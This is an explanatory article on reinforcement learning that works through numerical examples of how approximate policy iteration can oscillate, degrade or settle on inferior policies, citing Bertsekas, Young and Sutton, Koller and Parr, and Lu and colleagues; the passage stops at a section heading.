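# Policy oscillation and degradation in approximate policy iteration

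## What is approximate policy iteration, and why does the exact version never get worse?

Approximate policy iteration is a family of algorithms for sequential decision problems, in which each action brings a reward and also changes the situation in which the next action is chosen. It belongs to reinforcement learning and to the older field of dynamic programming. Each round first estimates how much reward the current decision rule will earn from each situation, then builds a new rule that takes, in each situation, the action that looks best under that estimate. If the estimates are exact, the new rule is never worse than the old one, and the process stops at the best possible rule after finitely many rounds. If they are inexact, neither guarantee holds, and the process can cycle between rules, settle on a bad one, or discard a good one that it had already found.

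### A machine with three states

For example, a machine can be in one of three states: new, worn or broken. A new machine can only run, which gives a reward of 2 and leaves it worn. A worn machine can run, which gives a reward of 2 and breaks it, or be serviced, which gives a reward of 0 and makes it new. A broken machine can stand idle, which gives a reward of 0 and leaves it broken, or be repaired, which gives a reward of −1 and makes it new.

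A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. For the machine, there are two actions to choose from only when it is worn or broken, so there are four policies without randomness. Later rewards count for less because a reward is multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, for each step into the future. For the machine, γ is 0.9.

The value function V of a policy gives, for each state, the expected discounted sum of future rewards under that policy. For example, a policy called Neglect runs the worn machine and leaves the broken one idle. Under Neglect, a broken machine is worth 0, a worn one 2, and a new one 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8. As in that last sum, the value of a state under any policy is the immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation. A problem with n states gives n linear equations in n unknowns,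 which a computer can solve exactly as long as n is modest.

### Exact policy iteration

The exact algorithm runs as follows.

1. Start with any policy π.
2. Evaluate it by solving the Bellman equation for V.
3. For each state s and action a, compute Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(next state)], the return from taking a once and following π afterwards. Let the new policy π′ take the action with the largest Q in each state, keeping the old action in case of a tie. This is the greedy step.
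4. If π′ is the same as π, stop. Otherwise go back to the evaluation with π′ in place of π.

Started from Neglect, the algorithm visits three of the machine's four policies:

| Policy | When worn | When broken | V(new) | V(worn) | V(broken) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | run | idle | 3.800 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
| Service | service | repair | 10.526 | 9.474 | 8.474 |
| Run-to-failure | run | repair | 11.033 | 10.037 | 8.930 |

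The values in every column rise from row to row, but the choice for the worn machine goes from run to service and back to run. Under Neglect, a breakdown ends all income, so service looks better than running (3.42 against 2). Once the policy repairs broken machines, a breakdown does less harm, and running looks better again (9.63 against 9.47). So exact policy iteration can reverse its decision about a single state, but it cannot return to an earlier policy.

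*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) gives a three-line version of the proof. Let T′ be the operation that takes any list of state values U and returns r(s, π′(s)) + γ E[U(next state)] for each state s. This is the expected value of following the new policy π′ for one step and then collecting U, discounted by γ.

1. T′V ≥ V in every state. The new policy takes the action with the largest Q, while V(s) is the Q of whatever action the old policy takes (or an average of several Qs, if the old policy is random), and neither can exceed the largest.
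2. T′ preserves order: larger values going in cannot give smaller values coming out, because probabilities and γ are never negative. Applying T′ to both sides of the first line over and over therefore gives V ≤ T′V ≤ T′T′V, and so on.
3. After n applications the starting list V carries a weight of only γⁿ, so the chain converges to V′, the value function of the new policy. Hence V′ ≥ V in every state.

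Exact policy iteration also stops at an optimal policy. If the greedy step changes the policy, some state has a new action with a strictly larger Q, and the value of that state strictly rises. No policy can then recur, and since there are finitely many policies, the process must stop. When it stops, V(s) equals the largest Q(s, a) in every state. Following any other policy for one step and then returning to the current one therefore gives at most V(s), and the same chain with the inequalities reversed shows that no policy does better. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) includes this last result in its statement of the policy improvement theorem, and *CertRL* (2020) gives a version of the theorem that the proof assistant Coq has checked.

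*Upper Bounds for All and Max-gain Policy Iteration Algorithms on Deterministic MDPs* (2022) represents the result as a graph with a point for each policy and an arrow for each possible improvement. Following the arrows never leads back to an earlier policy, but this doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finishes quickly. A problem with n states and two actions in each has 2ⁿ policies, and the best upper bound that *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) proves for the number the greedy version visits is on the order of 2ⁿ/n.

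### Why large problems need estimates

The exact method keeps one number for every state, and most interesting problems have far too many states for that. A Tetris board of 10 by 20 cells allows about 10⁶⁰ patterns of full and empty cells. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls this obstacle by its standard name, the curse of dimensionality. Function approximation gets around it by representing values with fewer parameters than there are states, but changing the estimate for one state then changes it for others. The Tetris feature set used throughout this literature reduces each board to 22 numbers. Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, traces it to his own work with Ioffe.

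Those numbers are called features. The most common approximation is linear, which means that the estimated value is a weighted sum of the features, and learning means finding the weights. In the machine example, wear is 0, 1 or 2 when the machine is new, worn or broken. The estimate 11.05 − 1.05 × wear then replaces three values with two parameters, and it is within 0.04 of each true value under Run-to-failure. Aggregation is a cruder scheme that puts states into groups with a shared value. If worn and broken form one group, both get 9.48 under Run-to-failure, halfway between their true values.

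The parameters are usually chosen by least squares, which minimises the sum of squared gaps between estimates and targets. The line and the halfway value are both least-squares fits with all states weighted equally. In practice, states are often weighted by the on-policy distribution, which is how often the current policy visits each state. Under Service, the machine alternates between new and worn and never breaks, so the broken state has no effect on a fit weighted this way.

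The targets can be computed in two ways. Monte Carlo evaluation runs the policy and adds up the discounted rewards. Starting from worn, Run-to-failure earns 2, −1, 2, 2 and so on, and after discounting, these first four rewards contribute 4.18 of the total of 10.04. In a problem with randomness, these sums are noisy because each one includes the randomness of every future step. Bertsekas (2018) writes in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this noise motivated fitting the Bellman equation instead of the sampled returns. This is usually done by bootstrapping, which estimates a state's value partly from the estimated values of the states that follow it. If the current estimate for broken is 8.73, the bootstrapped target for worn is 2 + 0.9 × 8.73 = 9.86. This target includes the randomness of only one step, but it also includes nine-tenths of any error in the estimate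 for broken.

More simulation reduces the noise but does not make up for having too few parameters. In his slides *Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming*, Bertsekas (2011) therefore separates stochastic pathologies, which are due to simulation error, from deterministic ones, which are due to the approximation. The cycles that gave the subject its name are deterministic and can occur without noise.

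### Where the proof breaks

Approximate policy iteration is the algorithm above with an estimate in place of V. The greedy step then takes the action with the largest *estimated* Q, so the first line of the proof, T′V ≥ V, no longer follows.

Suppose the current policy is Run-to-failure, which is optimal, and the evaluation is right except that it puts the broken state at 8.73 instead of 8.930. Running the worn machine now looks worth 9.857 and servicing it 9.930, so the greedy step returns to Service. On the true values, running is worth 10.037 and servicing 9.930, so T′V is below V by 0.107 at the worn state. The rest of the proof is still valid, but because T′ preserves order, it now carries forward a one-step loss instead of a one-step gain. Under Service the machine is back in the worn state every second step and takes the loss each time, so an evaluation error of 0.2 lowers the value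 of that state by 0.107 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = 0.563. The error bounds limit how large the loss can be in general, and they grow quickly as γ approaches 1.

A larger error in the value estimate does not always lead to a worse policy. The aggregated estimate of 9.48 for both worn and broken is off by 0.55 in each, far more than 0.2, but the greedy step still keeps the optimal policy because the estimate errs in favour of the right action. In his survey *Approximate Policy Iteration* (2010), Bertsekas calls the idea that a more accurate value estimate yields a better policy "a reasonable but by no means self-evident hypothesis".

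The second line of the proof can also fail when the evaluator both bootstraps and fits. Each application of the Bellman equation is then followed by a least-squares fit, which need not preserve order. If the target for broken rises by 6 and the other two stay the same, the best straight line through the three states drops by 1 at new. In the 2018 survey, Bertsekas calls this loss of monotonicity the fundamental mathematical reason for policy oscillation in methods of this type. He expects aggregation to behave better because it averages within groups, and an average cannot go down when a target goes up.

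### Four ways to fail

The step from Run-to-failure back to Service is an example of degradation, a fall in true return after a step meant to improve the policy. True return is the reward a policy actually earns, as opposed to what the evaluator predicts. What happens next depends on how the error varies with the policy.

If the evaluator undervalues the broken state when assessing Run-to-failure but not when assessing Service, the greedy step leads from each policy to the other, and the machine alternates between them forever. This is policy oscillation, the endless repetition of a cycle of two or more policies. Any cycle whose policies differ in value must contain at least one degrading step, because if no step lowered any state's value, a value that rose could never return to its starting level. Degradation can also occur just once, without oscillation.

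If the undervaluation of 0.2 persists under Service too, running the worn machine appears to be worth 9.45 and servicing it 9.47, so the process converges to an inferior policy. Such an error can easily persist because the machine never breaks under Service, and so never generates data that would correct the estimate. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, construct a case in which approximate policy iteration converges to the inferior of two policies. An observer would find it hard to tell such a run from a successful one. Bertsekas warns that convergence guarantees little about performance beyond a better error bound.

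Chattering occurs only in a variant of the algorithm that changes the policy before the evaluation is complete, which Bertsekas calls optimistic. The evaluator's parameters move gradually towards the values that fit the current policy, cross a boundary where another policy becomes greedy, and reverse direction. If the steps keep shrinking, the parameters can converge to a point on the boundary while the policy keeps switching forever, so learning can look finished to someone who monitors only the parameters.

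Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, list oscillation, chattering and convergence to possibly the worst policy as separate behaviours of two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa. Other papers use the terms more loosely. *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines policy oscillation as degraded performance of the updated policies, and *Approximate dynamic programming with (min,+) linear function approximation for Markov decision processes* (2014) uses "chattering" for any failure of the policies to converge. This confusion affected how early results on Tetris were interpreted. Performance improved fast and then declined severely, which the literature took for oscillation until Wagner (2011), in *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate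 policy iteration*, found evidence pointing to numerical instability instead.

According to Bertsekas, oscillation and chattering were first described in a talk he gave at a reinforcement learning workshop in April 1996, and then in *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*, the book he published with John Tsitsiklis the same year. Young and Sutton credit Geoffrey Gordon, also in 1996, with first observing that Sarsa can oscillate indefinitely, so who was first depends on whether one means the general account or the observation in a particular algorithm. Fourteen years later, Bertsekas still found "little apparent concern" about these problems among people who used the methods.

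## How can greedy improvement cycle between a good policy and a bad one?

The machine oscillated only when its evaluator made an error under one policy and not under the other. Such errors arise naturally when an evaluator has too few parameters, because the same features fit some policies well and others badly. The usual way to see when these errors lead to a cycle is to map the evaluator's parameter space and mark which policy is greedy at each point.

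### Greedy regions

Any setting of the parameters gives an estimate for every state, and so determines which action looks best there. The settings for which a given policy is greedy form that policy's greedy region. Together the regions cover the parameter space and overlap only at their boundaries, where two actions tie. Bertsekas calls this division the greedy partition.

The machine's linear evaluator estimates the value of a state as a − b × wear, where b is the value lost with each step of wear. The constant a doesn't affect any choice because it raises the value of every state equally. Running the worn machine earns 2 at once but leaves it broken instead of new, which lowers the estimated value of the next state by 2b. With a discount factor of 0.9, running looks better than servicing when 0.9 × 2b is less than 2, or b is below 1.11. Repairing the broken machine costs 1 and raises the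 estimated value of the next state by 2b, so repair looks better than idling when b is above 0.56. These two boundaries divide the plane of (a, b) pairs into three parallel strips, one for each of three policies. The fourth policy, which services a worn machine but leaves a broken one idle, would need b to be both above 1.11 and below 0.56, so no greedy step can produce it.

Evaluating a policy gives one point on this map, the parameters that best fit that policy. The slopes for the machine, with all three states weighted equally, are as follows.

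| Policy | Greedy when b is | Fitted b |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | below 0.56 | 1.90 |
| Run-to-failure | between 0.56 and 1.11 | 1.05 |
| Service | above 1.11 | 1.03 |

When iteration starts from Neglect, the evaluator fits a slope of 1.90, which is in the strip of Service. The greedy step therefore selects Service, whose fitted slope of 1.03 is in the strip of Run-to-failure. Run-to-failure has a fitted slope of 1.05, which is in its own strip, so the greedy step returns the same policy and the process stops. In general, approximate policy iteration stops at a policy if and only if that policy's fitted parameters lie in its own greedy region. Here it stops at the optimal policy, but only by a margin of 0.06.

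With exact evaluation, each state has its own parameter, and a policy's fitted parameters are its true values. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) cites the well-known result that, in this case, only the optimal policy's values lie in that policy's own region. With approximation, this guarantee no longer holds. A bad policy's fitted parameters can lie in that policy's own region, and the optimal policy's fitted parameters can lie outside the optimal policy's region.

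### Why a run that never stops must cycle

Suppose each policy has exactly one fitted parameter vector, evaluation always runs until it reaches that vector, and ties are always broken the same way. Each policy then has exactly one successor, the policy whose region contains the current policy's fitted vector. With M policies, a run of M + 1 steps must visit some policy twice. The successor depends only on the current policy, so the run takes the same steps after the second visit as after the first, and it repeats this loop forever.

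If the loop contains a single policy, the process has converged. The loop can also contain several policies, and with approximation there may be no policy whose fitted vector lies in its own region, in which case the run must end in a longer loop. Because M is usually extremely large, the argument gives no useful limit on the number of iterations before the run enters the loop, but Bertsekas writes in his 2018 survey that policies tend to repeat after only a few iterations.

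A problem can have several loops, and the starting policy determines which one the process ends in. Bertsekas compares this to gradient methods, which can end in different local minima depending on where they start. Policy iteration can behave worse than this comparison suggests, because a greedy step can replace a good policy with a bad one, while gradient descent with small enough steps never ends with a higher objective value than it started with.

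The argument does not cover an evaluator that uses a fresh random sample each time, because the same policy can then have different successors on different visits. It also does not cover the optimistic variant, which can chatter.

### Two states and one weight

The standard example, restated here in rewards instead of costs, comes from Bertsekas's 2010 paper. It has two states, and the agent has a choice only in state 1, where it can try to stay or leave. If it tries to stay, it succeeds with probability p and earns 1; otherwise it moves to state 2 and earns nothing. Leaving always takes it to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to state 1, both with no reward. Let p be 0.99 and γ be 0.9.

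Staying is the right policy because it is the only way to earn any reward. Its true values are 9.81 in state 1 and 8.83 in state 2, while leaving is worth 0 in both.

The evaluator has a single weight w and estimates the value of state 1 as w and state 2 as 2w. For any positive w, state 2 looks twice as good as state 1, although it is slightly worse under the staying policy. A failed attempt to stay leads to the same place as leaving, so only successful attempts matter when comparing the two actions. A successful attempt is worth 1 + γw by these estimates, and leaving is worth 2γw. The greedy partition of this one-dimensional parameter space therefore has a single boundary at w = 1/γ, or 1.11, with staying preferred below it and leaving above it.

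The example evaluates a policy by bootstrapping, with states weighted by the on-policy distribution, which is how often the policy visits each state. The bootstrapped targets depend on w, so the solution is the w that stays the same when it is refit by least squares to the targets it produces. This condition is called the projected equation. With a single weight, it requires the gaps between estimate and target to sum to zero over the states, after each gap is multiplied by the state's feature (1 or 2) and its on-policy probability.

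Under the staying policy:

1. The target for state 1 is 0.99 + 0.9 × (0.99 × w + 0.01 × 2w) = 0.99 + 0.909w. The estimate is w, so the gap is 0.091w − 0.99.
2. The target for state 2 is 0.9w. The estimate is 2w, so the gap is 1.1w.
3. The agent visits state 1 a hundred times for every visit to state 2. The equation is therefore 100 × 1 × (0.091w − 0.99) + 1 × 2 × 1.1w = 0, or 11.3w = 99, and w is 8.76.

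This is far above the boundary of 1.11. The estimate for state 1 is 8.76, which is fairly accurate, but the estimate for state 2 is 17.52, about double its true value. Leaving now appears to be worth 0.9 × 17.52 = 15.77 and staying 8.95, so the greedy step selects leaving.

Under the leaving policy, the agent spends equal time in the two states. The gaps are w − 1.8w = −0.8w in state 1 and 1.1w in state 2, so the equation is −0.8w + 2.2w = 0, which gives w = 0. This evaluation is exact because the true value of leaving is 0. At w = 0, staying looks better by 0.99, its expected immediate reward, so the greedy step switches back to staying. The true value of state 1 then alternates between 9.81 and 0 for as long as the process runs.

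The 2010 paper and Bertsekas's later survey differ from the numbers here in two small ways. Both print the coefficient for the leaving policy as 5 − 9γ. It should be 5 − 4γ, which is the 1.4 in the equation above, but the error doesn't affect the result because the other side of the equation is zero. Both also count the reward for staying only on success when they draw the boundary, but in full when they fit the weight. Using the full reward in the fit would make w 8.85 instead of 8.76.

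The transitions in this example are random, but the calculation uses their exact probabilities, so it has no sampling error that more data could reduce. The cycle also occurs over a wide range of parameter values. With γ = 0.9, it occurs for every p above 0.64, and with p close to 1, it occurs for every γ above 0.5. Making the staying action less reliable can stop the cycle. At p = 0.6, the fitted weight is 0.97, below the boundary, and the process settles on staying.

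### Would a different evaluation method help?

The greedy partition depends on the features and the problem, but not on how the weights are fitted. Bertsekas concludes that different evaluation methods tend to end in similar cycles. But the evaluation method determines where each policy's parameters fall in the partition, and in the two-state example this can decide the outcome. The leaving policy gets w = 0 under every method in the table below, so only the evaluation of the staying policy matters. The staying policy's true values are 9.81 and 8.83.

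| Targets | Weighting of states | w | Estimates for states 1 and 2 | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped | on-policy | 8.76 | 8.76, 17.52 | leave |
| Monte Carlo | on-policy | 9.60 | 9.60, 19.21 | leave |
| Monte Carlo | equal | 5.49 | 5.49, 10.99 | leave |
| Bootstrapped | equal | 0.43 | 0.43, 0.86 | stay |

The Monte Carlo rows assume unlimited data, so they are least-squares fits to the true values. The policy still cycles in these rows, so the cycle does not require bootstrapping. Reweighting the states would not prevent it either. Matching state 1 alone gives a w of 9.81 and matching state 2 alone gives 4.42, so every weighting gives a w in that range, which is entirely above 1.11.

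Only the bottom row keeps the good policy, though its estimates are less than a tenth of the true values. Equal weighting gives state 2 much more influence than its rare visits would, and its bootstrapped target pulls w down so far that state 2 no longer looks worth a detour. The equal-weight Monte Carlo fit is much closer to the true values but leads to the wrong action. Bertsekas's 2011 slides give a similar case in which policy iteration finds the optimal policy with bootstrapped evaluation but misses it with Monte Carlo evaluation. The greedy step depends on the estimated difference between states 1 and 2, which an evaluator can get badly wrong while fitting the overall level well.

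### Reversing the reward

Now suppose we change only the reward for a successful attempt to stay, from 1 to −1. Leaving becomes the optimal policy, with a value of 0 in both states, and staying has values of −9.81 and −8.83.

The boundary moves to w = −1.11. As before, leaving is greedy above the boundary and staying is greedy below it, because a high w makes state 2 look attractive. The fitted weight for leaving is still 0, which is now above the boundary, and the fitted weight for staying becomes −8.76, which is below it. Each policy is therefore greedy with respect to its own fitted weight, so the process keeps whichever policy it starts with.

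If the algorithm starts with staying, it keeps a policy that loses almost 1 at every step when it could lose nothing. The estimate for state 1, −8.76, correctly shows that staying is bad. But the same weight puts state 2 at −17.52, so leaving looks even worse, at −15.77 against −8.95 for staying. The agent occasionally visits state 2 when an attempt to stay fails, so the error isn't due to a complete lack of data. More data of the same kind would give the same weight of −8.76.

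Runs that converge have a better error bound, but in this example the cycling version at least returns to the good policy every second round. Bertsekas uses the two versions to show how hard it is to predict whether and how a problem will oscillate. Both have the same features, transitions and evaluation method, but changing the sign of one reward turns an unavoidable cycle into two stable policies.

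### A cycle without a good policy

Bertsekas's cycle includes the optimal policy, so testing each policy and keeping the best would find it. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2013) gives an example where this would not help. Four states, numbered 0 to 3, are arranged in a row, and the middle two give a reward of 1. The agent can move left or right, but with probability 0.1 it goes the opposite way. The best policy moves towards the middle from both ends and collects a reward on 90% of steps.

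The evaluator fits a parabola to the four state values, weighting states by the on-policy distribution. Suppose the current policy always moves right. The agent then spends about 89% of its time in state 3 and about 0.1% in state 0, so the parabola fits well at the right end and is almost unconstrained at the left. Koller and Parr found that it ranks state 0 above state 1, although state 0 gives no reward and state 1 does. With γ = 0.9, for example, their true values are 2.57 and 2.89, but a parabola fitted to the true values with these weights gives 3.01 and 2.74. The fitted values fall from left to right, so the greedy policy always moves left. By symmetry, evaluating that policy makes the next greedy policy always move right again. Each policy collects a reward on only 11% of steps.

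When Koller and Parr weighted all four states equally, the parabola ranked states 0 and 1 correctly, and the process reached the optimal policy two steps later. So the features were adequate in this case, and the on-policy weighting caused the cycle. Such weighting is natural for predicting how well the current policy will perform, but improving the policy also requires accurate estimates for states it rarely reaches, because a different policy would visit those states.

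### How common are such cycles?

Two small examples prove that cycles can happen, but not how often. In his 2018 survey, Bertsekas writes that oscillations "tend to occur generically" with bootstrapped least-squares methods, often in very simple problems. He supports this with the two-state example rather than a count over many problems. Koller and Parr mention that several researchers had observed oscillations on a variety of problems. Some conditions rule out cycles, and aggregation satisfies them, but they exclude many useful sets of features.

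The main reason for doubt is that modern evaluators have far more parameters. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* considers oscillation an unlikely explanation for the policy changes it observes in neural networks, because networks of that size should be able to represent any value function reasonably well. This argument is strong for the two-state example, where a second weight would make the evaluation exact and end the cycle. It is weaker for Koller and Parr's example, because a network that could represent the right values may still not learn them for states that are almost absent from its data.

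*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* points out that crossing from one greedy region to the next often has no effect on performance, since the policies on either side may differ only in ways that don't affect the return. In the two-state example, however, the single boundary separates a policy with value 9.81 from one with value 0. Examples built to have such boundaries can't show how often they occur in large problems or how often a run crosses them.

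## Can the process settle on the worst policy, even when its evaluations are exact wherever it goes?

Young and Sutton give examples in which approximate policy iteration can move to the worse of two policies and stay there, even though the evaluator is exactly right about every state on the current policy's path. In the two-state cycle, by contrast, the evaluator gave one of the states that the good policy visits about double its true value. Young and Sutton's examples show that fitting the visited states more closely isn't enough to keep the process from settling on the worse policy.

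They trace this to the mismatch that also caused Koller and Parr's four-state cycle. Evaluation concentrates on the states the current policy visits, but the greedy step also needs values for the states that other actions would lead to. If the policy never reaches such a state, its estimated value can be almost anything, depending on how the evaluator generalises.

### Five states and three parameters

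Every episode starts in state A, the only state with a real choice. Going left leads through B and D, going right leads through C and E, and the episode ends after either path. The first move gives no reward, each of the next two gives a reward, and there is no discounting. The two rewards on the left path always add up to 0 and those on the right path to 2, so going right is best.

The evaluator uses aggregation, with one value for A, one shared by B and E, and one shared by C and D. A policy that always goes left visits only A, B and D, and one that always goes right visits only A, C and E. Each policy visits one state from each group, so three parameters can match the true values of those states exactly. But the greedy step at A compares B with C, and each policy visits only one of them. The estimate for the other is the value of the last state on the policy's path.

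The three examples differ only in the order of the rewards.

In the oscillating example, the left path gives rewards of −1 and then 1, so D is worth 1 and B is worth 0. The right path gives rewards of −1 and then 3, so E is worth 3 and C is worth 2. When the policy goes left, the evaluator correctly assigns 0 to B but assigns D's value of 1 to C, so the greedy step switches to the right. When the policy goes right, the evaluator correctly assigns 2 to C but assigns E's value of 3 to B, so the greedy step switches back. The true return alternates between 0 and 2 forever.

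Suppose the left path gives rewards of 1 and then −1, and the right path gives 3 and then −1. B and C are still worth 0 and 2, but D and E are now both worth −1. Whichever path the policy takes, the state it avoids gets an estimate of −1, which is lower than the correct value of the state it enters. Both policies are therefore stable, and the process keeps whichever one it starts with.

The worst-case example combines the left path from the start-dependent example, with rewards of 1 and then −1, and the right path from the oscillating example, with rewards of −1 and then 3. When the policy goes left, C gets D's value of −1 and looks worse than B at 0, so the policy keeps going left. When the policy goes right, B gets E's value of 3 and looks better than C at 2, so the policy switches to the left. The process therefore always ends up on the left path, the worse of the two.

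The same calculation works for a policy that goes right with some probability ρ. Both paths have the same length, so the on-policy distribution weights the states on them by ρ and 1 − ρ, and the least-squares value of a group is the weighted average of its two members:

- estimate for B = (1 − ρ) V(B) + ρ V(E)
- estimate for C = ρ V(C) + (1 − ρ) V(D)

| Example | Left rewards | Right rewards | Estimate for B | Estimate for C | Greedy step goes right when |
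|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | −1, 1 | −1, 3 | 3ρ | 1 + ρ | ρ < 1/2 |
| Start-dependent | 1, −1 | 3, −1 | −ρ | 3ρ − 1 | ρ > 1/4 |
| Worst-case | 1, −1 | −1, 3 | 3ρ | 3ρ − 1 | never |

Subtracting the estimate for B from the estimate for C gives ρ times the reward for leaving C, minus (1 − ρ) times the reward for leaving B. The last reward on each path cancels out. In the worst-case example, the process would still go left if we raised the last reward on the right from 3 to a million. The final policy may therefore be arbitrarily bad, as Young and Sutton say. In the one remaining combination of reward orders, with −1 then 1 on the left and 3 then −1 on the right, the greedy step always goes right. So the order of the rewards alone determines whether the process finds the best policy, finds the worst, cycles, or depends on its start.

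The bottom row of the table also shows that exploration doesn't help in the worst-case example. Trying the right path more often raises both estimates by the same amount, so B stays ahead by 1.

Suitable parameters exist, since any setting that gives C's group a higher value than B's makes going right greedy. The evaluator can therefore represent the optimal policy, and it can evaluate that policy with no error on the states the policy visits. The fit uses true returns, without noise or bootstrapping. Yet the parameters fitted to the optimal policy lie outside that policy's greedy region.

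Once the process has settled on going left, its estimates for A, B and D are 0, 0 and −1, all correct, so comparing predicted with actual returns would reveal no discrepancy. The errors are at C, where the estimate is −1 instead of 2, and at E, where it is 0 instead of 3. Testing every policy in the run and keeping the best would fix the oscillating example. In the worst-case example, it would help only if the run started with a policy that goes right often, because the greedy step never produces one.

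### Value iteration and learning algorithms

Approximate value iteration is a related method that doesn't fully evaluate each policy. In each round, it refits the estimates to one-step targets. Each target is the reward for the best-looking action plus the current estimate for the next state. In Young and Sutton's version, the refit again weights states by the on-policy distribution. They prove that the two methods have the same fixed points if the estimates are linear and each deterministic policy has exactly one parameter setting with zero error on the states it visits. All three examples meet these conditions, so value iteration has no fixed point in the oscillating example, two in the start-dependent example, and one in the worst-case example, which is the inferior policy.

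Value iteration and policy iteration can behave differently even though they have the same fixed points. In the oscillating example, the policy alternates under value iteration too, but each time it returns to a path, the estimate for the first state on that path is 2 lower than the last time, without limit. In the worst-case example, value iteration that starts from estimates of zero settles on going left within two rounds. Young and Sutton state that it converges there, but this is true only from some starting points. If the policy goes left and the shared estimate for C and D starts below −2, the updates cycle between the two policies instead.

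Young and Sutton tested whether algorithms that change the policy and the estimates gradually avoid these problems. They ran three such algorithms 30 times each on every example, with a step size of 0.05. One was Q-learning, which learns a value for every action in every state and bootstraps from the next action with the highest estimated value. It took a random action 5% of the time. The other two were actor-critic methods, which shift the action probabilities of a stochastic policy (the actor) towards actions that look better under a learned value function (the critic). One critic learned from full Monte Carlo returns, and the other bootstrapped.

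In the worst-case example, all three algorithms consistently converged to the inferior policy. Q-learning tended towards the better policy at first, then suddenly got worse as its estimates became more accurate for the states it visited. Stopping the run early would therefore have given a better policy than letting it finish.

In the start-dependent example, every algorithm had runs that ended at each of the two policies, and some runs of the bootstrapping actor-critic seemed to reach neither. In the oscillating example, Q-learning kept switching, while both actor-critic methods settled on a stochastic policy for which B and C had about the same estimate. With a Monte Carlo critic, the formulas in the table give equal estimates at ρ = 1/2, where the average return is 1, half of the available return.

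Small steps don't help in the worst-case example because they slow the updates without changing their expected direction. At every ρ, the critic's estimate for B ends up above its estimate for C, so the actor keeps moving left. REINFORCE, an older Monte Carlo policy gradient method, avoids this because it follows an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the true return instead of using value estimates to choose a direction. The gradient estimate averages 2ρ here, so the expected update always increases ρ. The drawback is that this estimate is noisy, which is the main reason people use learned value functions.

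### Small neural networks

Making B and E share a value may seem contrived, so Young and Sutton built a version in which a neural network has to learn its own grouping. Each state corresponds to a separate interval on a line, and the network receives a random point from that interval as its input (A is always the same point). A network with two hidden threshold units can cut the line into three pieces, which is enough to separate the three states on one path. But because of the order of the intervals, separating A, C and E puts B in the same piece as E, and separating A, B and D puts C in the same piece as D.

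They trained deep Q-networks (DQN), which combine Q-learning with a neural network and a memory of past transitions, using smooth sigmoid units instead of thresholds. They ran each example 30 times with two hidden units and 30 times with four. They chose the step size that worked best after 500,000 episodes for the four-unit network in the worst-case example, and used it for all runs.

| Example | Four hidden units | Two hidden units |
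|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | good policy | persistent oscillation and lower return |
| Start-dependent | good policy | many runs first approached the inferior policy, but all ended at the better one |
| Worst-case | good policy, after very slow learning | usually the inferior policy; 7 of 30 runs oscillated instead |

The results in the oscillating and worst-case examples largely match those from the aggregated versions, so the mechanism doesn't require hand-made groups. The start-dependent example did better than the theory predicts, and Young and Sutton leave open whether this is general to DQN or specific to their set-up.

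Two extra hidden units were enough to reach a good policy in every case, which supports the view that the problem is rare in large networks. Young and Sutton reply that common benchmarks can't settle the question. An Atari 2600 game takes up 2 to 4 kilobytes, while agents that play it can have over a million parameters, or about 4,000 kilobytes. Agents in more complex worlds will have far less capacity relative to their environment. They add that large networks may be affected too, because training never fully optimises an evaluation, but the only evidence for this in their experiments is the slow learning of the four-unit network.

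### Delusional bias

*Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) gives another explanation of why such methods miss good policies. A bootstrapped target is computed as if the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value in the next state. When an evaluator has limited capacity, there may be no parameter setting that makes all the actions used in different targets greedy at once. The targets then contain values that no available policy can achieve. Lu and colleagues call this delusional bias.

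Their main example has four states in a row, without discounting. Advancing moves the agent to the next state, and advancing from state 4 pays 2 and ends the episode. Stopping ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it pays 0.3 and has a 10% chance of moving the agent to state 4. The evaluator has two weights, w and u, and gives these estimates:

| State | Advance | Stop |
|---|---|---|
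| 1 | 0.8w | u |
| 2 | 0.8w | 0 |
| 3 | −w | 0 |
| 4 | −w | u |

Advancing from state 2 looks better than stopping only if w is positive, and advancing from state 3 looks better only if w is negative, so the policy that advances everywhere and earns 2 is unavailable. The best available policy stops in state 1 and advances from state 4, earning 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 on average. It is greedy at w = −2 and u = 0.5, and these weights give the correct values for both actions.

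Q-learning doesn't stay there. At w = −2, advancing from state 3 is estimated at 2, so 2 becomes the target for advancing from state 2, where the estimate is −1.6. The update raises w to close that gap, but this also lowers the estimate that set the target. When the agent explores half the time, the weights settle near w = −0.235 and u = 0.279. Stopping in state 4 now looks better than advancing, and the greedy policy earns only 0.3. When Lu and colleagues exclude the inconsistent updates, Q-learning finds the best available policy.

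They also tried small grid worlds in which each action's features were random numbers. The classical methods ended with policies worth zero in 9 of 10 trials on a 4 × 4 grid with four features, and in all 10 trials on a 5 × 5 grid with five features. Their algorithm came close to the global optimum. For each action, it stores several candidate values, each with the parameter settings consistent with it, and drops a candidate when no setting is left. This guarantees the best available policy in problems small enough to tabulate, but checking consistency is NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

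Young and Sutton regard delusional bias as closely related to their mechanism, and in both cases fitting one value distorts another that the greedy step needs. But delusional bias in the strict sense can't explain the five-state examples, because they contain only one real choice and the evaluator can represent either option, so no two assumed actions conflict. Delusional bias also arises from bootstrapped targets, while the five-state failures occur with exact Monte Carlo values. A method that only removed inconsistent targets would not fix the worst-case example. Lu and colleagues' full algorithm would fix it, because it keeps separate values for the two policies.

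### An apparent contradiction with an older theorem

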